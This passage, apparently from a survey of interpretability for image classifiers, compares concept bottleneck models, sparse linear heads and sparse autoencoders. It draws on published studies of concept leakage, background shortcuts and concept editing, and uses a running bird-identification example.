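M-CBM's phrase in this example correctly describes the bird, so the birdwatcher has nothing to correct in it. The error is in the classification head, where any yellow patch counts toward the yellow-headed species. She could reduce that weight or add a concept for where the yellow is, but either change also affects predictions for other photographs.

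### Three questions about an explanation

These reports mix answers to three questions: which inputs the head used, what those inputs mean, and how the backbone computed them.

With a linear head, we can calculate exactly how much each input contributes to a score, whether or not the inputs have names, because the contributions add up to the score. Sparsity keeps the list of contributions short. If a design lets other information reach the head, the concept values give an incomplete explanation. Saralajew and colleagues measured this by training a new linear classifier on only a model's concept values. For a concept embedding model, the new classifier identified 69.7% of the birds, compared with 76.9% for the model itself. When they trained both on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 52.2% and 67.5%. That model's concept values therefore leave out part of the information it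 uses.

Concept names are supposed to describe what the concepts mean, but the evidence for them varies by method. A bottleneck with human labels has a measured concept accuracy, M-CBM has machine labels, and a sparse head has a person's guess from a few pictures. High concept accuracy on the birds is weaker evidence than it looks. Saralajew and colleagues found that the shared species lists agree with the labels for individual photographs on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A detector whose output exactly matched the annotators' labels for each photograph would therefore score about 82% against the species lists. The usual scores of about 95% require predicting properties typical of the species that the annotator did not record in the photograph.

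Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the human labels for individual photographs, without the images. The best reached 37.5% accuracy, about half of what bottlenecks achieve. They treat this figure as a reference point, not a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a yes-or-no label cannot record the degrees of colour or shape that an image shows. Even so, the gap suggests that the concept values contain a good deal of information that the concepts' names do not describe.

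None of the methods explains how the backbone computed its output. Debole and colleagues call a bottleneck's concept extractor a black box, and De Santis and colleagues say there is still no systematic way to tell whether a model learned a concept as intended or through a misleading correlation. The same is true of the features of a sparse head.

#### Looking for the wing on the bird's head

Saralajew and colleagues got a partial answer by using BagNet backbones, which compute each feature from one small patch of the picture. A researcher can therefore trace a concept value to the patch that produced it. The table gives the species accuracy of a linear classifier trained on these concept values.

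| Backbone | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, sees most of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patches of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patches of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patches of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, concept accuracy fell by 5 points, but species accuracy fell by 29. Much of the species information in ordinary concept values therefore seems to come from outside the small area that a concept such as "black wing" describes. Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the backbone may change more than the patch size.

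Even local features did not always respond to the right part. With the shared species labels, the strongest patch was close to the correct part in 80% of cases for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts. The model often predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many species. Training on labels for individual photographs raised the body figure to 46%, but the tail and leg figures were only 8% and 4%.

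Blurring a part of the bird tests the same thing for any backbone. In the concept embedding model, blurring the part that a concept names changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases but lowered the concept's value by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a user watching the concept values would barely have noticed that the part was blurred.

The misclassified blackbird's low value for "white wing patch" may therefore not come from the wing. If the model computes that value from the head, the birdwatcher can look at the wing to check whether the value is right, but not to find out why the model gave it.

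### Zeroing a feature and correcting a concept

Both interventions on the blackbird gave the right species, but the birdwatcher needed to know more to set feature 2 to zero than to correct "yellow head". To correct "yellow head", she only had to look at the head, and she could have done this without recognising either species. Nothing in the photograph showed that feature 2 should be zero. She chose zero because she already knew that the answer was wrong and which feature had caused it.

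The difference shows on a photograph that the model classifies correctly, such as the yellow-headed blackbird in the first section, where feature 2 was 1.0 and feature 3 was 0.5. Zeroing feature 2 gives the yellow-headed species −0.20 and the red-winged species 0.45, so the correct answer becomes wrong. Entering the true value for "yellow head" on the same photograph raises it from 0.9 to 1 and leaves the answer unchanged.

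Zeroing a feature also removes the evidence from everything else it responds to. If feature 2 responds partly to the yellow border and partly to the shape of the bill, the birdwatcher who zeroes it because of the border also deletes the evidence from the bill. Zeroing is therefore useful for finding out what a decision depended on, but it works poorly for giving the model a fact.

Naming a concept does not guarantee that a person can correct it properly. M-CBM's head receives logits, which De Santis and colleagues rescale to an average of 0. Setting a concept to zero does not mark it as absent, because zero means a probability of 50% before rescaling and the average across photographs after it. Corrections can also lower accuracy when a head relies on the exact concept scores, as happened with machine-made concepts in the robot experiments.

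### A shortcut that is not on the list

Suppose most training photographs of yellow-headed blackbirds show reeds in the background. All 112 attributes in the usual bird bottleneck describe the bird, so its explanation cannot include reeds. The reeds can still influence the answer by raising the value for "yellow head", and the user would see a wrong concept value without learning its cause.

A sparse head has no such list. If the backbone has a feature that responds to reeds and the head gives it a large weight for this species, the feature appears in the explanation. A person who looks at the feature's top photographs may notice the reeds even if nobody had thought to test for them. Wong and colleagues used this approach to find identity words in a toxicity classifier and water in the evidence for "snorkel". The method fails if the backbone spreads the reeds over many features or combines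 them with the bird's colour in one feature, or if nobody inspects the feature.

Automatic naming can hide a shortcut again. The scoring step that Gong and colleagues use to avoid shortcuts would probably remove "reeds" from the vocabulary. Information about the reeds could still reach the head through other phrases, but "reeds" would no longer appear in the explanation.

M-CBM keeps concepts of this kind, so the user has to judge them. In its skin model, some minor concepts for ordinary moles concern skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 misnamed these concepts because the skin around the mole was highlighted. A dermatologist would have to rule out the more serious possibility that the classifier actually uses skin tone.

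### Concept cones

Named concepts and SAE units can both be directions in the backbone's feature space, so they can be compared directly. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* compares them by testing whether a few SAE units can together reproduce a human concept.

For directions d₁, …, d_c, the concept cone is the set of all vectors

α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_c d_c, with every αⱼ ≥ 0

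The weights cannot be negative because concepts and SAE units are either absent or present to some degree. Suppose an SAE has a unit for red patches with direction (1, 0) and a unit for white wing patches with direction (0.6, 0.8). A bottleneck concept with direction (0.8, 0.4) lies in the SAE's cone because it is the sum of half of each unit's direction. The concept "yellow head", with direction (0, 1), lies outside the cone. The closest point in the cone is (0.48, 0.64), whose squared length is 0.64, so the SAE covers 64% of this concept.

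The study uses four main measures.

- Coverage is the share of the bottleneck directions' squared length that the SAE's cone can reproduce, with a penalty that favours using few units.
- Alignment takes each SAE unit's best match among the bottleneck concepts, once by direction and once by values on the same pictures, and averages the results.
- R² measures how well a weighted sum of SAE units predicts the concept values, with 1 for a perfect prediction.
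- The F1 score compares the 20 most active units with the 20 most active concepts on each picture.

The researchers tested the measures by comparing a trained SAE with an untrained one, whose directions are random. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Collection and SAE | Coverage | R² | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Birds, untrained | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
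| ImageNet, trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untrained | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The untrained SAE has much higher coverage because random directions spread out and form a wide cone. High coverage is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found human concepts, and the researchers recommend reading all the measures together. The trained SAE scores better on the other three measures, but only slightly better on the birds. With a vision transformer as the backbone instead, alignment on the birds was 0.092 for both SAEs.

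The R² of 0.96 on the birds is weak evidence of agreement, because the untrained SAE reaches 0.85 and enough units of any kind can jointly predict the concept values. The F1 score of 0.09 is more relevant to explanations, and it indicates that the SAE's most active units rarely correspond to the bottleneck's most active concepts.

On the bird data, SAEs that allow more active units had better coverage, R² and F1 but worse alignment of directions. The researchers found the best compromise with about twice as many units as features. Two other SAE designs reached a coverage of 0.73, compared with 0.25 for the design in the table.

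The comparison treats the bottleneck as a partial reference, so an SAE should not score lower for finding additional concepts. But the alignment score averages over all SAE units, so every useful unit without a counterpart in the bottleneck lowers it. Although both methods give directions in feature space, an SAE uses its directions to reconstruct the features, while a bottleneck only uses its directions to read concept values from them. The results describe how far the two sets of directions agree, and the researchers warn that human concepts are not ground truth.

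### When a missing concept creates a contradiction

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for disagreements that arise when a concept is missing. Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and knows two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, but if the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink. The traveller cannot explain this without the concept of depth.

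They give a similar case for telling gulls from terns. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tend to occur together, but a solid wing pattern tends to occur with white upperparts and without a gull-like shape. If the concept list omits the wing pattern, this unlisted feature separates two concepts that normally occur together.

Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to one SAE unit. The three are frustrated if Z and S₁S₂ have opposite signs. With invented values of Z = 0.3, S₁ = 0.5 and S₂ = −0.4, S₁S₂ is −0.20, so they are frustrated. The frustration of a pair of concepts is the largest absolute value of S₁S₂ across units where this happens, which is 0.20 here if no other unit gives more.

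#### Similarity that depends on the task

An ordinary comparison of directions counts every difference equally, including those that do not affect the answer. Parisini and colleagues therefore weight directions by their effect on a black-box classifier. If p is the probability it gives to one class and g is the direction in which its score rises fastest, they average

p(1 − p) g gᵀ

over training examples near the decision boundary and call the result F. The similarity of two directions u and v is then

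uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu · vᵀFv)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classifier's predicted probability p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99 or 0.01, so cases with p near 0.5 count most.

They also derived how accurate a classifier can be if it knows only some of the concepts, assuming linear relations and normally distributed values. Take one known and one unknown concept that count equally towards the answer, and let b describe how they vary together. If the remaining variation of the unknown concept is 1 and there is no other noise, the formula becomes

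accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan(|1 + b|)

With b = 0, accuracy is 75%. With b = 0.4, the known concept also carries information about the unknown one, and accuracy is 80%. With b = −0.4, the two tend to cancel, and accuracy drops to 67%. A missing concept therefore reduces accuracy more when it tends to offset the known ones.

Simulations on 600 artificial datasets were consistent with this. Frustration made concept bottlenecks less accurate in both their predictions and their concept values. A black-box classifier did equally well whether the missing concepts opposed or reinforced the known ones. The task-weighted measure detected frustration, but ordinary similarity did not reliably detect it.

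The evidence from real data is weaker. For gulls and terns, and for sarcastic news headlines, Parisini and colleagues trained one bottleneck with two concepts and another with a third added. Adding the third concept reduced the measured frustration between the original two (p = 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). The ten measurements came from overlapping training sets, so they were not independent. The researchers also chose trios of concepts they knew to be frustrated. The result is evidence that the measure responds when a known concept is missing, but nobody has yet used it to discover an unknown one.

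If it works for that purpose, a builder could use it to choose which SAE unit to inspect when a concept list seems incomplete. Someone would still have to work out what the unit means and label it.

### Adding chosen concepts to a sparse autoencoder

Two systems combine both approaches by giving an SAE some units with fixed names and leaving the rest free.

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) began with an SAE of 65,536 units on CLIP's image encoder. They scored each unit on how well its values matched a phrase, and on whether raising its value made the language model LLaVA mention that phrase when answering questions about a blank white picture.

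About 39% of the units scored above average on matching and 44% on steering. 19% scored above average on both, close to the 17% expected if the two scores were unrelated. A clear name is therefore weak evidence that changing the unit will have the expected effect.

The SAE also had no unit for 27% to 45% of the concepts on two lists for ImageNet, although it was trained on ImageNet pictures. These figures are probably too high, because each unit gets only its best-matching phrase, so a concept counts as missing if a near-synonym always matches better.

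CB-SAE deletes the units with the lowest combined scores and keeps about 30,000. It then adds units for concepts the user wants that the SAE lacks. CLIP supplies the training labels. The table gives the scores for LLaVA, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Units | Match with phrase | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted units | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept units | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
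| CB-SAE as a whole | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Kulkarni and colleagues report that CB-SAE improves interpretability by 32.1% and steering by 14.5% on average across three models. Nearly all the gain in the table comes from deleting poor units, since the kept units alone score about as well as the whole system. The added units matter because the user can choose them. The tests covered text answers and generated pictures, so they do not show whether CB-SAE would help a birdwatcher correct a species identification.

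*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each chosen concept a score for whether it is present and a map of where it is. A vision-language model and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, supply the training labels. After training the part of the model that represents these concepts, the researchers freeze it and train 36 free units to capture what it leaves out.

The maps helped tie the concepts to the right regions of the image. On photographs of faces, the named part rebuilt the network's features with an error 1.4 to 1.5 times as large for the background as for the face. For a concept embedding model, the two errors were about equal, so its facial concepts also carried information about the background.

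Ding and colleagues then edited concepts in a network that classifies faces as male or female. They set "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 for misclassified men and to 0 for misclassified women, which corrected many of the answers. But they chose these values from the true class, not by looking at the face. Setting "beard" to 1 for a clean-shaven man makes the concept value wrong, even if the network then gives the right answer. The experiment shows control over the network, so it is closer to zeroing feature 2 than to correcting "yellow head".

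The concept scores may be more useful for detecting mistakes and altered images. On the face photographs, they were slightly less decisive when the network was wrong. They also separated ordinary pictures from those altered to fool the network, with a ranking score of 0.94 to 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5. The differences were smaller on ImageNet. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the machine labels can lead to a wrong interpretation of the network, and that their maps suit objects better than textures or abstract properties.

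For the blackbird, a hybrid of this kind could in principle report "yellow head" as a correctable concept and also show an active free unit for reeds. Neither system has been tested this way.

### Comparisons with the same people

A limited search found no study in which the same people used both a bottleneck with human-labelled concepts and a sparse head on unnamed features. The cone study applies both approaches to the same backbones, but it compares directions and values and does not test whether people understand them.

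The user studies described earlier do not fill the gap. Schrodi and colleagues compared two sets of machine-made concepts, and Wong and colleagues tested how well people could predict a classifier's choice from a sparse head and from a dense one.

*ConSim* (2025) automates this kind of prediction test for concepts extracted without labels. It treats the extracted concepts and the rest of the network as an unsupervised concept bottleneck, so a similar test could in principle include bottlenecks with human-labeled concepts.

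The choice of task could determine which method does better in such a comparison. Asking people to predict the classifier's answer would favour a short list of inputs, even if some have no names. Asking them to correct a wrong answer without knowing the species would favour named concepts, because people can't tell what the true value of an unnamed feature should be. Asking them to find reeds in the background would favour a method whose explanation can include something that nobody listed.
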